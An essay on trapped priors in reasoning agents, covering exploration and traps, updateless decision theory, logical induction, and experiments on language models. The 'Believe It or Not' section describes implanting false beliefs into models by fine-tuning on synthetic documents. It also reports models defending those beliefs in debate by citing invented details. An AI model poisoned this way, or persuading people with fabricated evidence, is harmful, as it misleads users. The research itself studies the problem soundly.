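Another remedy is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random, weighted by its current credences, and acts for a while as though that environment were certainly the real one. Then it draws again. An agent that is 99% sure an option is fatal will act as though it were harmless in about one draw in a hundred. If the option really pays 0.9, the agent will find out. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that such an agent's expected shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks to zero in every environment the agent considers possible, but doesn't establish how quickly.

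Leike and colleagues add that this guarantee should be "taken with a grain of salt". It compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position. In an inescapable trap every action is equally bad, so a trapped agent counts as acting optimally. To compare the agent with one that never made the mistake, they need to assume recoverability, which means roughly that an agent that has acted badly until now can switch to the best policy and regain most of what it lost.

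Thompson sampling also doesn't protect an agent whose fear is justified. If an option really is fatal, an agent that is 99% sure of this will still try it sooner or later. The chance that it avoids the option for 500 draws is less than 1%.

Learning the truth may not be worth the lost reward, even when no action is fatal. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one lever gives slightly less than 1 point, exactly one of many other levers gives 1 point, and the rest give nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 other levers, the first lever gives 0.99 points, and the agent has 1,000 pulls. A Bayesian agent that discounts the future enough will stay with the first lever, never learn which lever is best, and lose 10 points in total. A Thompson sampler will try about 500 levers on average before it finds the best one, and lose about 500 points.

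Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about traps in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The theorem applies to an agent that is guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment, and it assumes that the real world offers no way to approach maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues count the second outcome as incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself.

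The proof depends on the agent having to try everything. Suppose it tried some course of action ten times and then gave up on it. There is a computable environment that looks exactly like the real one so far, but in which an eleventh try brings maximum reward forever. The agent would fail in that environment, contrary to its guarantee. The same argument applies after any number of tries, so the agent must keep trying every course of action for as long as it has the opportunity. If each try of some course of action has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving all the tries is zero.

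One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but realised that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal.

Cohen and colleagues think it seems reasonable for an agent like AIXI to stop exploring. In one example, a first button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button gives nothing until some unknown step, then gives 1 at every press. The agent starts with a 50% credence that the second button will never work and a 25% credence that it already does. It discounts future rewards by 10% per step. Pressing the second button once to check is worth about 0.59, against 0.5 for staying with the first, so it should explore. If it presses at step 100 and gets nothing, its credence that the button will ever work drops to 1 in 103. Another press is then worth at most 0.46, so it should never press the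 button again. If the button starts working at step 500, the agent will never get the higher reward. To rule this out, it would have to keep giving up the first button's reward to press one that will probably never work.

An agent can avoid part of this dilemma if someone else explores for it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor does. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a similar agent that asks for help when its situation is unlike any it has asked about before. Such an agent must become extremely reliable, because its chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at every step. A 99.9% chance at each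 of 1,000 steps leaves only a 37% chance overall. Neither method guarantees that the agent will discover something the mentor would never dare to test.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers agents that have no mentor but may decline to act. He proves that an agent that always begins by exploring can suffer an infinite expected loss, and that when every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely learn which actions are beneficial. In such a world, an agent must either risk disaster or remain ignorant.

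### Agents bound by their original prior

An updateless agent keeps to the policy its original prior favoured, so unlike the agents described so far, it might not act on the truth even if it learned it.

The standard argument for being updateless is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Someone who can reliably predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100 and give you nothing in return. If it lands tails, they pay you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

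½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450

so you would gladly commit to paying. But if you have seen the coin land heads, paying simply loses $100. An agent that makes the best choice given what it now knows will refuse, and will therefore win nothing after tails. An updateless agent pays. It knows perfectly well how the coin landed, but it acts as it would have wanted to before it knew.

Good's theorem does not cover this case, because the predictor responds to how the agent would use the information. Making its act depend on the answer, as Ahmed and Salow recommend, costs the agent the $1,000.

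In 2024, the AI safety researcher Martín Soto argued against the view that updateless reasoning will solve bargaining problems between superintelligent machines. He sees a basic trade-off between the benefits of using new information and the strategic benefits of not letting it change what an agent does. An agent that commits too early could be bound by whatever it believed at the time.

Suppose two agents want the same territory. If one insists and the other yields, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both insist, they fight and each loses 10. An agent that waits to see what its rival does can avoid a fight, but a rival who knows this will insist, so waiting costs it 1. Now suppose an agent starts out 90% sure that its rival will yield. Committing at once to insist is worth

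0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1

which is better than −1. If the rival starts with the same opinion, it will commit too, and both will lose 10. A little more thought might have shown either agent that the other was about to commit. But each has a reason not to let its decision depend on such thoughts, because a rival could exploit that. Soto calls this a commitment race and regards it as a form of trapped prior.

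Soto argued that being clever doesn't guarantee that superintelligences would avoid such an outcome. Cleverness is enough for problems of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at Go, but bargaining with each other is more like trying to beat a copy of yourself, which gets harder as you improve. Better bargainers are better at reaching agreements, and also at tricking each other out of a larger share. Soto did not claim that disaster was likely. Superintelligences might discover reliable signs of which information is safe to use, and coordinate without trouble. But Soto thought it less likely than not that most of them would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and cooperate easily.

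Yudkowsky disagreed that updatelessness is a refusal to learn. For an updateless agent, learning means responding to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, so "you should never need to remain ignorant of anything". In his view, updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by information, because knowing more never disrupts its plans. The only exception would be if some perverse agent punished others merely for knowing things, to its own detriment.

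Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but said the issue was whether its actions should depend on what it learns. An agent has to decide this using its prior, and Soto saw no rule that gives the right answer for every prior. Two agents with different priors may therefore make conflicting commitments, even if both later learn every relevant fact.

Yudkowsky's reply seems right about belief, since nothing in updatelessness requires an agent to have false beliefs or avoid evidence. It does not resolve Soto's concern, which is about acting on true beliefs. But that concern is limited, because when nobody is predicting the agent or responding to its policy, the policy that looks best from the prior is usually to learn and then act on what you learn. An updateless man would ask the engineer about the footbridge and cross if she said it was sound. His prior would constrain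 him only when he dealt with others who react to the kind of agent he is, or in situations the prior did not account for.

Soto pointed out that an updateless agent does whatever looks best from its prior, and that any prior will leave out a great deal about the real world, especially one with other complicated agents in it. This counts against another participant's later suggestion that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an ordinary one because it can adopt the policy of updating whenever that looks better.

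Cole Wyeth makes a related argument in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* about updateless decision theory (UDT), the formal version of the idea. Wyeth expects agents with reasonable priors to come to agree in practice as they learn more, but thinks an updateless agent loses this protection. In its strongest form, UDT tells an agent to keep every commitment it would have made at some earlier time, perhaps even before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. Any fault in the prior then has far greater effects.

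The theory's founder, Wei Dai, applied it to mathematical beliefs as well as factual ones, and Wyeth thinks this makes the danger much worse. Suppose a new agent has not yet worked out whether 1,001 is divisible by 7, and gives it a probability of one in seven. A predictor who has not worked it out either offers a version of the coin game. If 1,001 is not divisible by 7, the agent will receive $1,000, provided that it would have paid $100 if it were. From the agent's prior, being willing to pay is worth

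6/7 × $1,000 − 1/7 × $100 ≈ $843

The agent then does the division and finds that 1,001 is 7 × 143. It now knows that the $1,000 was never a possibility, but it pays anyway. If the predictor repeats the offer every day, the agent will pay each time. In Wyeth's words, such an agent may follow a stupid strategy forever "simply because it at one point ...".

With the coin, an updateless agent can at least say that tails was a real possibility. The reason to keep paying is less clear when arithmetic rules out the other case. One participant in the debate over Soto's argument proposed that agents ignore their observations in this way but always act on their calculations. Soto doubted there was a sharp line between the two and expected some agents to see an advantage in ignoring calculations too.

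Wyeth suggests two remedies. One is a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent has become intelligent, though nobody has shown how to build one. The other is to let the agent make commitments as it goes along, using everything it knows at the time. But an agent that can modify itself without restriction from the start may still bind itself while it knows almost nothing.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a third remedy. When an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it revises its original prior to include it and then reconsiders its commitments. This would help an agent that had overlooked a possibility, but not one that had considered it and badly misjudged its probability, because that agent has not become aware of anything new. An agent might also stop being open-minded early on if it already believed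 that its rivals would exploit any commitment it was willing to revise.

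## Whether a more capable reasoner would repair its own blind spots

Three arguments suggest that a mind far more capable than any human's would not stay stuck in these ways. Each rules out some blind spots, but even together they leave room for others. First, the mind's successes suggest that it has few false beliefs. Second, any false belief it did have would clash with other things it knew. Third, it could examine its own workings and fix whatever it found.

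### The argument from success

The table gives the chance that an agent with a badly wrong belief would still complete 1,000 varied tasks without a failure.

| How often the false belief makes a task fail | Chance of 1,000 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| Once in 100 tasks | 0.004% |
| Once in 1,000 tasks | 37% |
| Once in 10,000 tasks | 90% |
| Never | 100% |

A belief that ruined one task in a hundred would almost certainly have caused a failure within the thousand tasks. The lack of failures supports Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligences built in the real world will escape trapped priors, at least for beliefs their work keeps depending on. It is also strong evidence against faults that affect every subject. An agent that counted verdicts, like the woman with the phobia, would go wrong about suppliers and software as well as dogs, and would not have got through the tasks. Any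 blind spots left in a very successful agent are therefore probably narrow, such as an odd starting belief about a single subject.

The same record is weak evidence against a belief that rarely matters, and no evidence against one that never does. Which beliefs matter depends on the agent's goals. Suppose fish feel pain, but a program that trades shares in fishing companies is sure they don't. Its profits depend on catches, fuel prices and what shoppers believe about fish, and it can predict all of these without being right about whether fish feel pain. An agent with the same belief that wanted to spare fish pain would be failing at its own goal, but it might never find out, like whichever of Anna and Ben was wrong about the village.

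An error can also lose an agent a lot of reward without leaving any evidence. An agent with a dogmatic prior never sees the reward it gives up, and if it already does better than any human, nobody else will notice the loss either.

### The argument from connection

Yudkowsky argues in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) that facts leave traces on one another. He doesn't go as far as the science-fiction novel he quotes, in which a fully competent mind can reconstruct a whole universe from one fact, because a pebble from a beach doesn't determine the Earth's countries and politics. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, he imagines someone who picks up a pebble from a driveway and tells a geologist that it came from a beach. The liar doesn't know what geologists know about rocks, so he can't tell which detail will expose the lie. A reasoner with a false belief has a similar problem, because it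 must explain away every trace of the truth.

Suppose a reasoner is sure that polar bears have never existed. It might say that the white bears in zoos are bleached brown bears. Bleach doesn't change a bear's genes, so it must add that geneticists in many countries have made the same mistake or told the same lie. It also has to explain away the skeletons in museums, the hunters' records and the half-eaten seals. Suppose five such findings are independent, and each is a hundred times as probable if polar bears exist as if they don't. Together they multiply the odds that polar bears exist by ten billion, so even a reasoner that started at odds of one to a billion should end up at ten to one in favour.

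It could protect its belief by supposing that one enormous hoax explains all five findings, which would then count for much less because they would no longer be independent. But if there were such a hoax, somebody would have to be paying for it, somebody would probably confess, and an expedition with no hoaxers aboard should find no bears. A reasoner that planned on these assumptions would keep being wrong.

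Other false beliefs need no such defence because they lead to no false predictions, like a wrong guess about whether the tossed coin is a quarter. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog mentions the idea that the universe is five minutes old and came into being with every appearance of age. Someone who believes this expects the same fossils, starlight and memories as everyone else, so every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1. This person never has to deny anything further and could design rockets as well as anybody.

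Such a belief may still conflict with how a reasoner thinks about other things. Most people reject the five-minute universe because it is needlessly complicated, and a similar preference for simplicity leads them to expect the sun to rise tomorrow. Wyeth notes in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that, for a consistent Bayesian, beliefs about related things have to "pull on each other". A reasoner that preferred simplicity everywhere except on the age of the universe would be making an odd exception. But the exception would never lead to a failed prediction, and if it is part of the reasoner's prior, the odds rule will not remove it.

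Many truths lie between these extremes. Yudkowsky's own example turned out to be one of them. A geologist commented that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so an expert couldn't have spotted the lie. A more capable reasoner can find fainter traces. Palaeontologists once couldn't learn the colours of dinosaur feathers, but they have now inferred some from pigment structures in fossils. But no reasoner can find traces that don't exist, and it is unclear whether the wrongness of torturing an animal leaves any. A reasoner could know everything about the animal's pain and still deny that causing it was wrong.

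### The argument from self-inspection

A reasoner that could read its own code might be able to replace a bad prior directly. But it would first have to judge, using only its present beliefs, that another prior was more accurate.

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis compares this problem to choosing a consumer magazine when each magazine publishes its own ranking of consumer magazines. An inductive method is a systematic way of letting evidence determine degrees of belief. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Anyone who trusts a method that isn't immodest should switch to a rival that the method rates as more accurate, so immodesty is necessary for what Lewis calls "stable trust". But immodesty doesn't show that a method is good. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to check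 whether it was reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

One common measure of accuracy makes every coherent reasoner immodest. The Brier penalty for a credence is the square of its distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose a reasoner has credence p in a claim and considers switching to q. By its own estimate, the expected penalty after switching is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

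The last term is zero only if q equals p, so the reasoner expects any switch to make it less accurate. Here are the figures for a reasoner whose credence is 0.01.

| Credence it could adopt | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if the claim is false | Penalty it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.9703 |

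If the claim is true, the reasoner's present credence is the worst of the three. But the reasoner gives the claim only a 1% chance of being true, so it rates that credence best. A second reasoner with a credence of 0.99 would calculate the same expected penalties in reverse order. Even if the two could fully examine each other's minds, each would still prefer its own credence.

Philosophers call a measure strictly proper if, as here, every credence does best by its own estimate. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. *Scoring rules* examines an argument that credences should obey the laws of probability because this makes them more accurate, and finds that the proof fails if the exponent in the Brier penalty changes from 2 to 2.01 or 1.99. Immodesty depends on the exponent too. With an exponent of 3, a reasoner at 0.01 would expect to do best by moving to about 0.09, then from there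 to about 0.24, and so on towards 0.5. This drift doesn't repair anything, because it would be the same whether the claim was true or false. With an exponent of 1, the reasoner would jump straight to 0 and become certain of its mistaken belief.

Lewis's own theorem uses another measure, which averages a method's errors over many small samples. He applied this measure to a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Each method adds λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible outcomes, to the real ones. For a coin, λ = 2 gives Laplace's rule. Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample. If the sample is a single toss that landed heads, that method is λ = 0, which makes a reasoner certain that the next toss will also land heads. A reasoner that searched this family for a method it could stably trust would therefore find a very bad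 one. Lewis thought this result clearly unreasonable and proposed reconsidering his assumptions, including the measure of accuracy.

### How a reasoner could still find its mistakes

Immodesty concerns only changes of mind without new evidence. Suppose a test comes out positive 90% of the time if a claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A reasoner with a credence of 1% in the claim thinks there is a 10.8% chance of a positive result. That result would raise its credence to 8.3%, and a negative one would lower it to 0.1%. Its expected Brier penalty is about 0.0092 after the test, compared with 0.0099 now, so it expects the test to make it more accurate, even though it expects its average credence to stay at 1%. If the claim is true, five positive results in a row from independent tests would raise its credence to 99.8%.

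The reasoner's own track record can also be evidence. It might look up 1,000 past claims that it gave a credence of 1%. If it is well calibrated, about ten should have turned out true. If 80 did, it should give the next claim of this kind a credence closer to 8%, unless it has reason to think that claim is different. It could also consult other reasoners with good records, though their influence will depend on how much it trusts them, as with Anna and Ben.

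It may also doubt its own workings. Suppose it thinks there is a 2% chance that the part of it that deals with some subject is faulty, and that it would give the claim 50% if it ignored that part. Its overall credence should then be

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.02

This is double the original figure, and it may be enough to make further inquiry worthwhile.

Self-inspection should work best against faulty updating. A reasoner that counted its own verdicts as evidence could run its learning procedure on simulated dogs, only a tenth of them dangerous, and find that the procedure led to the belief that nearly all of them were dangerous, which is a mistake by the reasoner's own standards. It could also check for belief entrenchment by testing whether its current opinions predict the direction of its next updates. This check works even when nobody knows the right answer, and researchers have used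 it to test whether longer reasoning corrects or entrenches the beliefs of language models.

An odd prior that obeys the laws of probability is harder to detect, because it violates none of the reasoner's standards. A track record can expose it only if the truth about similar claims eventually becomes known. A reasoner with an excellent record on weather and chess must still use its prior to decide what that record implies about a subject on which nobody has ever confirmed an answer.

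### A design that cannot stay dogmatic about mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm for reasoning about mathematics that has proved guarantees against dogmatism. A perfect Bayesian can't be uncertain about mathematics, but this algorithm gives every mathematical statement a probability and improves these probabilities as it computes.

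"Logical Induction" models the reasoner as a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false. The reasoner's credence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper's algorithm achieves this by adding trading programs to a collection over time and choosing prices each day at which the whole collection can gain almost nothing.

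The prices must come to reflect any pattern that an efficient program could detect, because otherwise a trader could profit from it forever. For example, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, long before it can calculate the digit.

The same reasoning shows that a logical inductor can't stay dogmatic. Suppose the price of a statement that the axioms can never disprove falls towards zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. It would collect an unlimited number of shares without spending more than its dollar. Since the statement is never disproved, there is always a possible world in which each share pays $1. Garrabrant and colleagues count this as unlimited profit, which a logical inductor's prices don't allow, so the price can't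 go to zero. By a similar argument, the price of a statement that the axioms can't prove never settles at $1.

Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that logical inductors strongly trust their own reasoning process. Trusting future beliefs more is compatible with immodesty, since a reasoner can see no better opinion to adopt now and still expect to have a better one later.

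These guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if someone set all of a logical inductor's credences to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor. It would eventually recover, but no program can calculate in general how long a logical inductor needs to become confident of a provable statement. Such a program could be used to determine which statements are provable, and no program can do that for ordinary arithmetic. The guaranteed minimum credence can also be tiny, because it halves with every extra bit needed to describe the statement.

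Logical induction's guarantees also don't help an agent that is too afraid to look for evidence, because a logical inductor doesn't decide what to think about or how to act. The guarantees don't ensure that it finds the truth about statements the axioms can neither prove nor disprove, either. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that traders in a market that paid out only on proof would be betting on whether a statement is provable. Logical induction avoids this by considering every world consistent with the deductions so far. Its credence in an undecidable statement settles strictly between 0 and 1 in the long run, but the shares never pay out. The theorems don't guarantee that two logical inductors will settle on the same credence, and if they differ, neither will learn which was closer to the truth.

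### Subjects where nobody can check the answer

Wei Dai, who founded updateless decision theory, thinks that philosophy lacks the kind of correction that proofs provide. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. A proof can settle a debate in mathematics, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing flaws, but there may be no number of rounds that is always enough to settle a debate in philosophy.

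He compares philosophy to a machine that can revise its answer any number of times. The machine solves a problem if it eventually settles on the correct answer, but an observer never knows whether the current answer is final. The same is true of a logical inductor, except when a proof shows that an answer is final.

Dai argues that an AI could therefore be superhuman in other fields and still poor at philosophy. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, from early 2024, compares the problem to that of image generators, which were then notorious for giving people four or six fingers. Hands were hard because the training data contained few clear pictures of them, but developers could take more photographs, and anyone could see whether a hand looked wrong. Good philosophy is also scarce in training data, and nobody can quickly produce more of it, explain exactly what makes it good or easily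 tell whether a system is improving at it.

AI's achievements in mathematics fit this contrast. In 2026 AI systems produced new proofs that a computer program could check step by step, so nobody had to rely on the systems' own confidence, but no program can check a theory of personal identity this way.

The proofs are not strong evidence for Dai's view, because someone who thinks reasoning skill transfers between subjects would have predicted them too. They also weaken one of his reasons for it. In 2019 he thought machine learning could more easily copy how philosophers evaluate ideas than how they come up with them. But a new proof often needs an original idea, so coming up with ideas now looks like less of an obstacle, at least where they can be tested. Recognising which philosophical ideas are right may be the harder part.

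Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic and puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is an analogy with evolution. Understanding decision theory didn't help people's ancestors have more children, but selection for general reasoning still produced creatures that can do philosophy. People also seem to know many things they can't check, such as that stars still exist after they leave the visible universe. If general reasoning gave them this knowledge, a better reasoner might get more of it.

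Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman for using such transfer. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by having some give more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask those systems about philosophy.

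The plan would probably eliminate methods that are bad in general. But like the argument from success, it can't distinguish between two methods that give the same answers to every checkable question, however much they disagree about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning might only make a reasoner's beliefs more coherent. A reasoner with wrong moral starting points would then reach consistent but wrong conclusions.

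Agreement between the winning systems would be some evidence that they were right, but weaker evidence if they had all absorbed the same intuitions from human writing. In the discussion under Dai's 2019 essay, one participant proposed a similar test of building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and seeing whether they kept agreeing. The reply was that the models might all fail on whole classes of problems that nobody would think to test because nobody yet knew they existed.

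## What experiments on language models show

Unlike with a person, researchers can plant a false belief in a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot), make it reason for longer and measure its internal activity. This lets them test whether more reasoning corrects a mistake, at least in today's models.

Nobody knows whether language models believe things as people do, but the experiments don't depend on the answer. A model counts as believing a claim if it answers and acts as though the claim were true, and if its internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for other things it has learned. These signs can conflict, because a model can act as though a claim were true while internally representing it as false.

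### Implanting a false belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false beliefs in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The beliefs ranged from plausible to absurd. For each one, the researchers described a world in which it was true and had other language models write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the subject wouldn't keep coming up in its output.

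| Kind of falsehood | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| News from after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing the model has learned |
| Earlier news | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports in the training data |
| Technical | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Chemistry, if the model examines the claim |
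| Blatant | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic physics |

A model might repeat a claim without using it in other tasks, so the tests included tasks that never mentioned the claim. One false claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. The model generally applied the false temperature. A model that believed the false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

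The researchers then tested whether the model would give up the falsehood under direct pressure. They warned it that its latest training had included something false, and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the falsehood. They also had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, debate it for four turns and point out the contradictions. A model that had only received instructions asserting the falsehood often gave it up in the same tests. The models trained on documents mostly kept it, and in debates they often tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the invented documents.

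A belief this resistant to argument may still be only a strong prior. As far as the model could tell, the documents were evidence. If they had been independent and each had multiplied the odds by just 1.001, 40,000 of them would have multiplied the odds by more than 10¹⁷. After that, even a perfect Bayesian might barely change its mind over four turns of argument. The model's response to the warning is harder to justify. A reasoner that learned that its recent training had included a falsehood should discount what that training taught it, yet the warning lowered belief only slightly.

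### Thinking for longer

Llama 3.3 answers without a separate stage of reasoning, so Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They implanted six falsehoods and varied the length of its reasoning in four ways: they asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought; asked for increasingly rigorous analysis; told it to reason as if it had anything from five seconds to a full working day; and forced it to use an exact amount of text, by cutting its reasoning short or preventing it from stopping. Each time, they told it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and consistent with everything else it knew.

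None of the four methods consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one answer, the model noted that most recipes recommend 350°F, compared the two temperatures and still chose 450°F. Once the model had reached a conclusion in its reasoning, true or false, it rarely abandoned it. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training models to reason gives them no incentive to criticize their deeply held beliefs.

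More thought could not have corrected the story about Indonesia, because nothing else the model knew counted against it. But the six falsehoods in this test (two blatant, two technical and two about earlier news) all conflicted with something in the original training data, which the model could have used to catch its mistakes but mostly didn't.

The longest reasoning in the test was only about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 900 words. Beyond that, the model repeated itself. A model that can reason productively for hours or look things up might do better. On the other hand, Slocum and colleagues found that implanting beliefs worked at least as well in larger models as in smaller ones, and worked even on models that knew about the technique. They say it is unclear whether this will hold for much more capable systems.

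Training models on blatant falsehoods produced fragile beliefs. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage. Yudkowsky's argument about entangled truths would predict this. A false law of gravity conflicts with almost everything a model has read about planets and tides, far more text than the few news stories that a false report about a golfer contradicts. But these conflicts helped the model only when it was asked to look for errors, not when it was solving physics problems.

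Internal measurements gave similar results. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a true statement or a false one. The probe usually labelled the implanted falsehood true and the real fact false, except when the falsehood was blatant. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every one about news from after the training data and three of the five about earlier news.

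A model that could inspect itself this way might find some of its implanted beliefs, but it would tend to miss the most plausible ones. A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to disbelief. For example, the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up a trace of that.

### Measuring entrenchment without knowing the answer

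Slocum's team knew which beliefs were false because they had planted them. He and colleagues wanted a test that would work on questions nobody can yet answer. They relied on the rule that a correct reasoner's current opinion can't predict the direction of its next update. They recorded a model's belief at successive steps of its reasoning, on many questions, and fitted a straight line to the results:

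change in belief = β₀ + M × (belief before the change) + error

The slope M is called the Martingale Score, after the mathematical term for a process whose expected next value is always its present value. Correct updating gives a slope of zero. If the slope is positive, beliefs that start higher tend to rise more than beliefs that start lower, so opinions drift apart as the model reasons.

The experiment covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and three kinds of question. Some, from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, asked whether a future event would happen. Others were contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of their views. The rest asked whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract, its reviews and the replies to them. The researchers either gave the model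 no special instructions, encouraged it to think critically, or encouraged it to stick to its first view.

When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. The last column of the table shows how a model's ratings of two claims, initially 70% and 30% (a gap of 40 points), would change over five steps if each average score applied exactly at every step.

| Kind of question | Average score per step | Gap after five steps |
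|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 48 points |
| Accepting papers | 0.086 | 60 points |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | 65 points |

Telling the models to think critically hardly helped, although people can often reason impartially when told to. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. Having a model debate a copy of itself seemed to help more, but only in forecasting, where 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none was clearly different from zero. In debates about opinions and papers, nearly all the scores were still positive.

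Greater entrenchment was correlated with worse forecasts. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier penalty of 0.25. Models with an entrenchment score near zero did slightly better than that, while those with a score around 0.04 did worse. The correlation is between setups, so some other weakness could be causing both. He and colleagues found no such link for papers, and they suggest that the conference's decisions may be too erratic to use as correct answers.

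The main weakness is the measure of belief. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of reasoning and estimated how strongly it supported the claim. Other models' estimates correlated with GPT-4o's at about 0.75 to 0.78, and those of two people, who each checked about twenty problems, correlated at 0.88 and 0.72. This agreement is fairly good, but all the judges read the same text, which may not reflect what the model believes. A model might settle on its answer from the start but write as people often do, opening with a cautious remark and ending with a firm verdict. A judge would then see a weak opinion becoming a strong one in the same direction, and the score would be positive even though the model's belief never changed.

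Random errors by the judge can't explain the result, because they push the score in the opposite direction, a problem Akke and colleagues noticed in 2026. If a belief stays at 60% but the judge reads it as 70% and then correctly as 60%, the record shows a high belief that fell. If the judge first reads 50%, the record shows a low belief that rose. Either error makes the slope negative. For a simulated agent that updated perfectly, realistic noise produced a score of −0.035. Comparing each change with the reading one step before the change began brought the score back to about zero, because an error in that reading doesn't affect the change. If this kind of noise affected the 2025 experiment, the true entrenchment was larger than measured.

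### What happens when new data arrive

The models in that experiment mostly reasoned about material they already had. Akke and colleagues found the opposite problem when they gave models new data at every step. They tested five newer models (GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7) on planning experiments in biochemistry and materials science. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a few combinations of, for example, a solvent, a temperature and a ligand (a molecule that attaches to a metal catalyst). It then saw the results, which the researchers looked up in published data.

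A judge model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated how strongly it believed that each ingredient belonged to the best combination. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the combinations the tested model chose, and the two estimates largely agreed. After correction for noise, the Martingale Score was negative for every model on all six datasets where the researchers measured beliefs, which means the models changed their minds more than the evidence justified. The first results moved beliefs about three times as far as later ones did. Replacing the names of chemicals with labels, or removing all mention of chemistry, made little difference.

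The two findings are compatible, because a model might strengthen an opinion when it reasons without new information, yet abandon it too readily when data arrive. The 2026 models were also stronger, and neither experiment can show how much of the difference comes from that. Overreacting to data is a mistake too, but it does not produce a trapped prior, so that finding counts against the idea that stronger models will generally be less responsive to evidence than weaker ones.

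### Agents that have to look for evidence

An agent that reacts strongly to evidence still learns nothing from evidence it never collects. The models in the biochemistry study mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning, but they chose combinations close to those they had already tried. The reasoning models covered less of the range of possible combinations than a crude method that takes the best result so far and changes one ingredient at random. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand.

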